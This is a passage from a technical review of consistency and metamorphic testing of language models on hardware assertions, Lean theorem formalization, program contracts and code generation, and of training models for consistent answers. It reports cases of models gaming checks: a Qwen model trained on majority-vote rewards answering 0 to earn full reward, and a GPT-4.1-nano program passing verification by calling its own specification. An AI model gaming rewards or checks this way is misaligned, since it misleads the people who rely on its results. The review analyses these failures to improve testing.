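| Qwen | Parentheses | 69.8% | 58.6% | −21.3 to −2.2 | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek | Reordering | 53.2% | 58.2% | −5.2 to +15.6 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek | Parentheses | 53.9% | 49.8% | −13.7 to +6.1 | 27.0% |

The sixth case, DeepSeek after renaming, is the earlier example in which accuracy rose while 19.5% of the correct answers became wrong. After renaming, Qwen lost 21 correct answers and gained 18, so its accuracy fell by only one point.

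Only one of the six accuracy changes, Qwen's fall after the added parentheses, has an interval that excludes zero. This is modest evidence, because with six independent intervals and no real effects, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one excluded zero.

Both models lost the largest share of their correct answers when given extra parentheses, which is odd because these should make the grouping clearer. Aditi suggests several causes, including the way the models split text into tokens and the coding styles they learned in training, but the experiment can't separate their effects. People rarely put parentheses round every operand, so the code may also have been unfamiliar to the models. The intervals for invariance failure overlap (17.1% to 36.9% for DeepSeek with parentheses, 8.4% to 24.5% with reordering), so the ranking of the rewrites might not hold on other circuits.

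### How the assertions failed

The two models lost 183 correct answers across the six cases, and Aditi read 30 of them, five from each case. None was a scoring mistake. In two of the 30, DeepSeek had merged several assignments into one assertion, which broke the required format, but the logic wasn't necessarily wrong.

The other failures were mostly errors in the guard. After reordering, Qwen dropped the "not `a`" part of an else-if assertion. After renaming, it required an earlier branch condition to be true instead of false. After parentheses were added, it expanded "not (`a` or `b`)" to "not `a` or not `b`" instead of "not `a` and not `b`". The two differ whenever exactly one of the signals is true. DeepSeek also dropped some conditions and inverted others. These mistakes often involved branches other than the one with the altered text, so the models seem to have had trouble combining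 the conditions along the whole path.

The study is small, and its one author apparently judged the 30 failures without a second reader. The circuits contain only `if` statements, and some of the source data is synthetic. Both models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have made them less stable. The scoring treats every signal as true or false, though a real SystemVerilog signal can also be unknown or disconnected. There were no control runs. The results are good evidence that harmless rewrites can break correct assertions from these two models, but they give little indication of how often this happens with larger ones.

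### Theorem statements in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its main library, Mathlib, supplies thousands of definitions. A statement compiles if Lean accepts it as well formed, whether or not it is true.

In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (April 2026) tested whether models write equivalent Lean statements for two wordings of a theorem. They used 185 undergraduate theorems from ProofNet# and 244 competition problems from miniF2F. They wrote 60 fixed rewording rules, such as changing "if P then Q" to "whenever P, Q" or "abelian group" to "commutative group". Each rule changes one feature of the language and leaves formulas unchanged, so a failure is easier to trace than with a free paraphrase. They tested GPT-5.4, o3, o1, o4-mini and three open models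 with about 7 billion parameters.

A checker called BEq+ compared pairs of outputs. It assumes the first statement and searches for a proof of the second, then does the reverse. If both searches succeed, the statements are equivalent, but they may still be equivalent if a search fails. For example, o4-mini expressed "infinitely many solutions" once with Mathlib's definition of an infinite set, and once by matching a different solution to every natural number. The two versions mean the same thing, but BEq+ couldn't prove it.

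A successful search may not show that two theorems mean the same thing, because any two provable theorems are logically equivalent. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to "there are infinitely many primes", since each can be proved without the other. A checker like BEq+ is therefore informative only if its search is too weak to prove the theorems from scratch, which may not always be true for easy competition problems.

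Feng and colleagues found that between 19% and 56% of output pairs were equivalent, depending on the model and collection. Most of the other pairs included an output that didn't compile. On ProofNet#, the most common error was a name that doesn't exist in the version of Mathlib they used. For example, o1 correctly wrote `IsSimpleGroup` when given "if |G| = 132 then G is not simple", but wrote `SimpleGroup`, which Lean rejected, when given "|G| = 132 implies G is not simple". On miniF2F, invalid syntax and statements that Lean couldn't interpret were more common.

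When both outputs in a pair compiled, they were usually almost identical. Feng and colleagues compared the structure of 401 such pairs, and 266 matched exactly. If the models had misread the reworded theorems, many pairs would have compiled but meant different things. Feng and colleagues conclude that the weakness is mainly in writing valid code, not in understanding the mathematics. That seems right for the theorems the models could write in Lean, but these are probably the easier ones. A model may also misread a theorem and write invalid code for it, in which case only the coding error is visible.

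The share of equivalent pairs exaggerates the effect of paraphrasing, because a pair counts as not equivalent even if neither output compiles. The published compile rates for ProofNet# allow a more direct measure:

| Model | Original compiles | Paraphrase compiles | Both compile | Share of compiling originals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.7% | 11.4% | 9.7% | 17% |
| o3 | 18.1% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 21% |
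| o1 | 13.3% | 12.0% | 8.4% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 12.3% | 12.0% | 6.8% | 45% |

The average compile rates barely change, but in many cases the output for the original wording compiles and the output for the paraphrase doesn't. The groups are small, though; the 45% for o4-mini, for example, is 18 out of 40.

These compile rates also conflict with the main result. A pair can be equivalent only if both outputs compile. By these rates, that happened in at most 21% of pairs for the four OpenAI models, yet Feng and colleagues report that up to 56% of these models' pairs were equivalent. They don't explain the difference. Both sets of figures suggest that invalid code is the main problem, but the size of the paraphrase effect is uncertain.

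Invalid code is the safer kind of failure, since Lean reports it immediately and the model can try again. A formal statement with the wrong meaning is more dangerous, as another of the study's examples shows. The theorem is that for n > 1 the integers modulo n are not a group under multiplication. From the original wording, o3 wrote `¬ Nonempty (Group (ZMod n))`, which means that no operation makes them a group. This is false, because addition does. When "Prove that" became "We show that", o3 instead wrote that some integer modulo n has no multiplicative inverse. This is true, since zero has none, and it is why the theorem holds. Feng and colleagues count this as a change from correct to incorrect, on the grounds that the original output is equivalent to the collection's reference statement, but that would make the reference false too.

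### Paraphrases written from the answer

In an earlier study from November 2025, *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Lean and on Isabelle, another proof assistant. With one attempt per theorem, paraphrasing raised the compile rate in five of eight comparisons. Claude's rate in Lean rose from 37.5% to 47.2% with its own paraphrases, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 9.7% to about 7%.

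The gains probably come partly from added information, not just from wording. Moore and Shah made the paraphrases by giving a model the correct formal statement and asking it to describe that statement in English. These descriptions can include details that the original English leaves out, such as whether x is an integer or a real number, and those details make the statement easier to formalize.

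They also didn't test whether the outputs were equivalent, only whether each one compiled and how many words and symbols it shared with the reference. Embedding similarity was their only check that the paraphrases kept the meaning. So the study shows that compile rates depend on a theorem's wording, but not whether a model that formalizes a theorem correctly still does so after the theorem is reworded.

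### Whole proofs, with control runs

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (June 2026), Gui, Yang and Shi gave models a theorem and its proof in English and asked for both in Lean. They used 744 problems from miniF2F and MATH-500. Two language models each paraphrased every problem twice, once freely and once as numbered steps, which made five versions including the original. An output counted as correct if it compiled and a language-model judge found that both the statement and the proof matched the English.

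The paraphrases changed which model scored best. On miniF2F, ProofBridge, a small model trained for this task, got 21.3% of the original problems right, compared with 17.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini led on all four paraphrased versions, by 0.5 to 4.9 percentage points.

Much of this may be noise. For three of their seven models, Gui and colleagues generated eight outputs per input and measured how often two outputs disagreed on correctness. With ProofBridge on miniF2F, two outputs disagreed 18.4% of the time when they came from the same wording and 20.1% when they came from different wordings, a difference of 1.7 points. Across the three models and two collections, rewording added 0.2 to 1.7 points, though the interval excluded zero in five of the six cases.

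DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score on miniF2F changed too much to dismiss as noise, although the model wasn't one of the three. It got 1.2% right on the original wording and 12.7% on one set of paraphrases. Its compile rate rose from 5.7% to 28.7%, while the judge accepted the same share of its proofs (40.2%) both times. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that wording mostly affects whether the model writes valid code.

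Filtering out invalid code doesn't make the results stable. When Gui and colleagues had ProofBridge generate eight versions and kept the first that compiled, the compile rate on miniF2F rose from 37.9% to 87.3%. The share of comparisons in which two styles differed in correctness also rose, from 20.2% to 24.7%, partly because more successes meant more chances for one style to succeed where another failed.

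### Edits that change the meaning

A model that ignores its input passes every label-free invariance test. *LTLGuard* (2026) illustrates this with linear temporal logic, a language for describing behaviour over time in which G means "always" and F means "eventually". For example, "every message is eventually delivered" becomes G(message → F delivered). A translator that turned every requirement into GF(p ∧ q), "p and q are true together again and again", would be perfectly stable but almost always wrong. In the paper's small tests, one version of the translator scored 2/3 for stability on a group of reworded requirements, even though all its translations in that group were wrong.

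A tester can catch this with a meaning-changing control, an edit that should change the output. In the hardware study, for instance, changing `a && b` to `a || b` should change the guard. Aditi needed such a control less because its scoring compared every assertion with a reference, so a model that ignored the circuit would have failed.

A model may recognise a well-known theorem and reproduce its published formalization instead of translating the text it was given. Grading wouldn't catch this, because the output would be correct as well as stable under rewording. Only an edit that changes the theorem's meaning would reveal it.

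Gui and colleagues made 2,637 edits of this kind. For example, if a proof contains the step "from 2x + 3 = 17 we get 2x = 14", they might change the 14 to 16, which makes the step false. A faithful translation would keep the 16, and Lean would reject the step. A model that writes 14 has silently corrected the proof. In one real case, the edited proof rewrote 4 as 5², but ProofBridge wrote 2².

They also reversed symbols, such as ≤ and ≥, and deleted the reasoning behind a step while keeping its conclusion. The table shows how often models followed number edits on miniF2F, leaving out any output where the judge found neither the old number nor the new one:

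| Model | Followed an edit in the statement | Followed an edit in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| ProofBridge | 78.6% | 39.4% |
| ProofFlow | 52.8% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 66.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.8% | 4.1% |

ProofBridge and ProofFlow, the two systems built to translate proofs, did best but still restored the original number in most of the edited proofs. When reasoning was deleted from miniF2F proofs, models supplied it in 57% to 86% of the outputs that the judge could classify.

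For some models, the proof figures cover only a minority of outputs. The judge could classify only about 30% of Gemini's outputs for edited proofs, because some Lean commands do a whole calculation without writing out the intermediate numbers. Even counting every output, Gemini and the four models built to prove theorems followed fewer than 6% of the number edits in proofs.

Restoring the original isn't always a fault. Someone who wants a finished proof may be glad if the model fixes a slip, but someone checking whether a student's proof is right needs the model to keep it. The prompt asked for "correct Lean 4 formalizations" that compile, and a faithful translation of a false step usually won't compile. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt asking models to preserve errors might give better results. The instructions may also explain some of Gemini's changes to edited statements, since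 many of the edits had made the statements false. But Gemini may instead have remembered the originals, since both collections are public.

If a checker like BEq+ fails to prove that two equivalent statements are equivalent, it causes a false alarm in an invariance test. In a meaning-changing control, where the outputs should differ, the same failure makes the model pass when it should fail. The tester should therefore look for the edited number or symbol in the outputs, as Gui and colleagues did. The edit must also change the theorem's meaning. Changing "x > 0" to "x > −1" makes no difference if the theorem already requires x to be a positive integer.

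### Program contracts and loop invariants

The clearest rewriting result for program contracts comes from *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025), which introduced the FormalBench benchmark. Eight models wrote JML contracts for Java methods before and after rewrites that preserved the methods' behaviour. Flip rates ranged from 27.2% to 39.2%.

A verifier's verdict alone would be a poor measure here, because a model that wrote `ensures true` for both versions would get the same verdict each time. FormalBench also scores completeness by adding small faults to the code and counting how many faulty versions fail verification. This score covers only contracts that passed on the original code, and Misu and colleagues point out that CodeLlama-34B scored 100% for completeness with a success rate of 0.1%.

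Misu and colleagues renamed every class `Solution` and every method `solve` so that models couldn't guess what the code did from its name. They did this for every task, so there is no original version to compare with, and the results don't measure the effect of renaming.

There seems to be no published rewording test for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The nearest evidence comes from *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), in which GPT-4.1-mini read the numerical entry requirements of 96 clinical trials twice, formalizing them first as a specification and then as a program. Dafny checked whether the two agreed, and they did in 59.3% of the usable cases. Agreement fell from 78.6% for specifications with one to three conditions to 15.4% for those with eight or more.

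The two prompts used the same text, but one asked for a literal reading and the other for the clinical intent, so some disagreements may simply reflect the different instructions. Maji also found that a program written by the smaller GPT-4.1-nano passed verification by calling the specification it was supposed to match. This guaranteed that the two would agree, whether or not either was right.

Loop invariants also seem to have no published rewriting test. A loop invariant is a property that is true before and after every pass through a loop, and verifiers need one to prove most programs with loops correct. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025) found that models generated a correct invariant in at most 78% of cases and repaired a faulty one in at most 16%, but these figures don't show whether the models would still succeed if the same loops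 were rewritten.

Such a test would be fairly easy to build, for instance by renaming variables or turning `for` loops into `while` loops. It shouldn't require the two invariants to be equivalent, because a loop can have many correct ones. For a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, "the total so far is never negative" is a true invariant but too weak to prove that the final total is correct. The test should instead put each invariant into its own version of the program and check whether the verifier proves the same result for both.

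## Using equivalent inputs to catch wrong answers and to train models

The tests described so far measure a model before anyone relies on it, but the same relation can also check a single answer while the model is in use. If a model writes programs that behave differently for two wordings of one request, at least one program is probably wrong, so the user has reason to check them.

### Metamorphic prompt testing

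Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, turned this into a procedure for checking Python functions:

1. The model paraphrases the description of the task. The function's name, inputs and worked examples stay the same, so every program can run on the same data.
2. The model writes one program from the original request (the target) and one from each paraphrase.
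3. A fuzzer generates up to 20 inputs that exercise as much of the target's code as possible.
4. Every program runs on every input. If more than half of the paraphrase programs differ from the target on at least one input, the user gets a warning about the target.

One problem in HumanEval asks how many n-digit numbers begin or end with 1. For n = 2, ten numbers begin with 1 and nine end with 1, but 11 does both, so the answer is 18. A program that forgets the overlap returns 19. With a target and two paraphrase programs, the check could go like this:

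| Target | First paraphrase | Second paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 18 | warning, and the target is wrong |
| 18 | 19 | 19 | warning, but the target is right |
| 19 | 18 | 19 | no warning, though the target is wrong |
| 19 | 19 | 19 | no warning, though the target is wrong |

A stricter rule that warns of any disagreement would catch the third case, but no voting rule can catch the fourth, because programs that make the same mistake agree with each other. GPT-4 got this problem wrong without triggering a warning. The paraphrases hardly differed (one said "total quantity" and another "total amount"), and all the programs made the same mistake, though Wang and Zhu don't say what it was.

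They tested a GPT-4 model from November 2023 on all 164 HumanEval problems, and it wrote 24 wrong programs. With five paraphrases, the check caught 18 of them (75%) and raised false alarms on 12 of the 140 correct programs (8.6%). With seven, it caught no more and raised 16 false alarms. The stricter rule caught 20 wrong programs, but its false-alarm rate was 22.1%.

Wang and Zhu say that rejecting the flagged programs would raise GPT-4's accuracy from 85.4% to 89.0%, but 89.0% is the share of programs that the check classified correctly. Rejecting the 30 flagged programs would leave 134, of which 128 (95.5%) are correct. The user would then have to replace the 30 rejected programs, 12 of which were correct.

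Some false alarms came from bad paraphrases. One task was to write a function that removes "all elements that occur more than once" from a list, so 1, 2, 2, 3 becomes 1, 3. In the paraphrases, the function had to eliminate "any repeating integers" or "any duplicate integers", which many programmers would take to mean keeping one 2. This change of meaning seems a more basic problem than the similarity of the paraphrases to each other, which Wang and Zhu blame.

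Later systems have used other relations. MRSQLGen, described earlier, compares database queries. *METAMON* (2025) looks for mismatches between a program and its documentation. It reverses a check, for instance from "equals" to "does not equal", and asks the model about both versions. Accepting both is a contradiction, so this relation catches a model that always answers yes, which paraphrasing would miss.

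### Rewording compared with asking again

With five paraphrases, the model writes six programs instead of one. Generating the paraphrases takes up to five more calls, though these are short. Asking for several programs from the same prompt avoids those calls, so rewording is worthwhile only if it catches more errors.

Wang and Zhu tried this by giving the model the original prompt five times. The check caught 58.3% of the wrong programs, with a false-alarm rate of 7.1%. The two methods used the same number of programs but not the same number of calls. Rewording seems to help, but the difference is only four programs out of 24, which could easily be chance.

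Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, studied repeated sampling on its own with 16 models. They define incoherence, I, as the chance that two programs written from the same prompt give different outputs on a random input. The error, E, is the chance that one such program gives the wrong output. Whenever two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, so

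I ≤ E + E = 2E

An incoherence of 10% therefore means an error of at least 5%.

They used HumanEval and MBPP, a collection of 426 basic Python tasks. With ten programs per task, disagreement revealed 66% of the faulty tasks on HumanEval and 69% on MBPP, averaged over the models. The table shows how detection by GPT-4o depended on the number of programs:

| Programs per task | Cost of running MBPP | Faulty tasks detected, MBPP | Faulty tasks detected, HumanEval |
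|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.76 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | $4.40 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | $8.81 | 72% | 70% |
| 50 | $43.95 | 81% | 82% |

Going from ten programs per task to 50 costs five times as much and raises detection by about ten percentage points. With ten programs, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81% at almost the same cost. Even when all the programs for a task agreed, the average error on MBPP was 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks.

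Valentin and colleagues say that their method produces no false positives. This is true if the method is judging whether the model ever fails on a task, but not if it is judging a particular program. If nine of ten programs are right and one is wrong, the method correctly warns that the model sometimes fails, but a program picked at random would probably be right. The guarantee also assumes that each input has only one right output, which may not be the case when a request is vague. Their detection rates aren't comparable with Wang and Zhu's, because Valentin and colleagues count a task as faulty if any of its programs fails.

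The best comparison with equal numbers of answers comes from mathematics. In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had a model attempt each problem 40 times and took the most common answer. They either used the original wording for all 40 attempts or divided the attempts among paraphrases. They tested two models on four datasets, which gave eight comparisons. Accuracy was higher than with the original wording in all eight when they used eight plain paraphrases, in five when they used four, and in only one when they used two.

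With eight paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gained between 0.5 and 3.0 percentage points, tested on at most 300 problems per dataset. When all 40 attempts used a single paraphrase, it did worse than with the original wording on every dataset, so the gains seem to come from varied wording rather than better wording. But paraphrasing took eight calls in addition to the 40, and the study measured the accuracy of a vote, not the detection of errors. None of these studies compares rewording with repeated sampling using the same number of calls.

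### Training on rewritten examples

Warning that an answer may be wrong does not change the model. Terragni notes that a developer can respond to a violation by changing the prompt or filtering the output, but that the cause may lie in the model itself. Training the model on equivalent inputs is meant to remove that cause.

The most direct way to train a model with equivalent inputs is to add rewritten examples to the training data with the same labels, as CodeFort did for code generation. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) trained four models to classify and compare programs, using both code and its equivalent rewrites. The models became more robust on these tasks, and their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved. Such a gain is more convincing if the test uses kinds of rewrite absent from training, because a model that has learned to ignore variable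 names may still fail on a rewritten loop.

### Learning to write equivalent programs

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEMREP*, instead trained a model to produce the rewrites. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In the first half of training, the model rewrote programs. It scored 1.3 points if the rewrite compiled and another 0.5 if it gave the same outputs as the original on a set of tests. Exact copies didn't count, though a copy with renamed variables did. In the second half, the model learned to edit code according to instructions. When later given an editing task, it first wrote an equivalent version of the code and then edited that version.

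The comparison model, also based on QwQ-32B, spent the same number of training steps on editing alone. Li and colleagues tested both on EditBench, a set of real editing requests, before and after changing the comments, syntax and layout of the code:

| Model | Accuracy, original code | Accuracy, rewritten code | Same result both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.9% | 47.2% | 76.9% |
| QwQ-32B trained on editing alone | 53.7% | 50.9% | 75.0% |
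| SEMREP | 57.4% | 53.7% | 88.9% |
| o4-mini | 57.4% | 53.7% | 83.3% |

SEMREP's accuracy on the original code was 3.7 points higher than with editing alone. The percentages fit a test of 108 tasks, so the difference is probably four tasks. Rewriting the code lowered SEMREP's accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and the comparison model's by 2.8. Only the last column shows a gain in robustness, and it also counts tasks that a model failed both before and after rewriting.

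If every changed result is a task that went from pass to fail or back, SEMREP lost eight of its 62 correct answers (13%) and the comparison model lost 15 of its 58 (26%). But the same calculation gives 14.5 lost answers for untrained QwQ-32B, which is impossible. Perhaps the original accuracy comes from a separate run, or the last column also counts tasks that failed different tests each time. Per-item robustness probably improved, but we can't tell by how much from the published figures.

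The abstract reports a 6.7% gain in robustness over the comparison model, but the table shows a gap of 13.9 points. The 6.7% figure matches SEMREP's relative lead over o4-mini. The models ran at temperature 0.7 without control runs on unchanged code, so some of the changed results are random variation, and SEMREP may look more robust only because it varies less from run to run. SEMREP chose its own rewrites in training rather than practising a fixed set used in the test, but it probably used some of the same kinds, such as renaming.

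*Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to paraphrase factual questions. The model gets no reward for a paraphrase if another model judges that the meaning has changed, and it gets more reward if the paraphrase differs from its others of the same question. Similar training might help avoid the near-identical paraphrases that weakened Wang and Zhu's check, though the paraphrasing model would also learn from the judge's mistakes.

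### Rewarding equal answers

A third approach is to reward a model for giving the same answer to every wording. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) did this with systems that search a collection of documents before answering. Part of the inconsistency came from the search. On a set of trivia questions, the documents retrieved for two paraphrases of a question overlapped by only about a third on average. Agreement between the answers, as rated by a language-model judge, rose from 77.8% to 88.5% when every paraphrase got the same documents.

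Training rewarded each answer for the wording it shared with answers to the other paraphrases. For questions with short answers, it also rewarded correctness. Agreement rose, and accuracy held steady or improved. But the accuracy scores cover the original questions and the agreement scores cover the paraphrases, so neither shows what share of right answers stay right after rewording. One language model wrote all the paraphrases, so the tests show that the training carries over to new questions but don't show whether it carries over to new kinds of rewording. For questions with long answers, training rewarded only similarity, so a model could earn the reward by answering "It depends on the circumstances" every time.

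In *The Art of Interrogation*, Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) used relations that sometimes require the answer to change. If a model says that the boy in a picture is left of the cat, it should say the opposite about the mirror image. A model that always answers "true" fails this test. A model that guesses would still pass half the time, so they pair K answers to the original with K answers to the altered version in the way that gives the fewest consistent pairs. A guessing model then scores about 1/√(πK), or 14% for K = 16.

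Uscidda and colleagues report that this training, which used no labels, came close to the accuracy of training on the true answers. They also report that the gains carried over to other spatial tasks and from indoor to outdoor scenes. A model that always swapped left and right would also satisfy the mirror relation, so the method presumably works because the models start out right more often than wrong.

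### How a model learns to be consistently wrong

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, however the question is worded. If training rewards the model for matching another of its own answers, the correct answer gets an average reward of 0.4 and the wrong one gets 0.6. Training makes the wrong answer more likely, which raises its reward further, until the model gives it every time. The chance that two answers agree rises from 52% to 100%, while accuracy on that question falls from 40% to zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for training that rewards the majority answer.

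Average accuracy can rise even as training makes a model consistently wrong on some questions. Suppose a model answers each of 70 questions correctly in 60% of wordings and each of another 30 correctly in 40%, for an average accuracy of 54%. If training makes it always give its more common answer to each question, its average accuracy rises to 70% and its conditional robustness to 100%, but it now gets the other 30 questions wrong in every wording.

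In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on majority votes learned to answer 0 to unrelated science problems. On a question about a sugar solution, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer, and it received full reward because all its attempts agreed. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that when a larger Qwen model was trained on competition mathematics, agreement among its answers rose much faster with majority votes than with true labels, without a matching gain in accuracy.

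*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that such training sometimes improves a model at first and then collapses. One safeguard it covers detects when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority takes over. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that these rewards can sometimes replace checking against true answers, but says it is still unsettled when label-free training works.

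Rewarding correctness as well changes the incentive. Let α be the weight on agreement and γ the weight on correctness, and let p and q be the chances of the right answer and the wrong one. The right answer earns αp + γ on average and the wrong one earns αq, so the right answer pays better if

γ > α(q − p)

In the example, γ has to be more than a fifth of α. If γ is at least as large as α, the right answer gets a higher reward whenever the model gives it at all. This requires an oracle during training. For code, the oracle can be a test suite that scores the programs the model writes for each wording.

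Training for agreement alone also weakens metamorphic prompt testing, because it removes the disagreements that trigger a warning.
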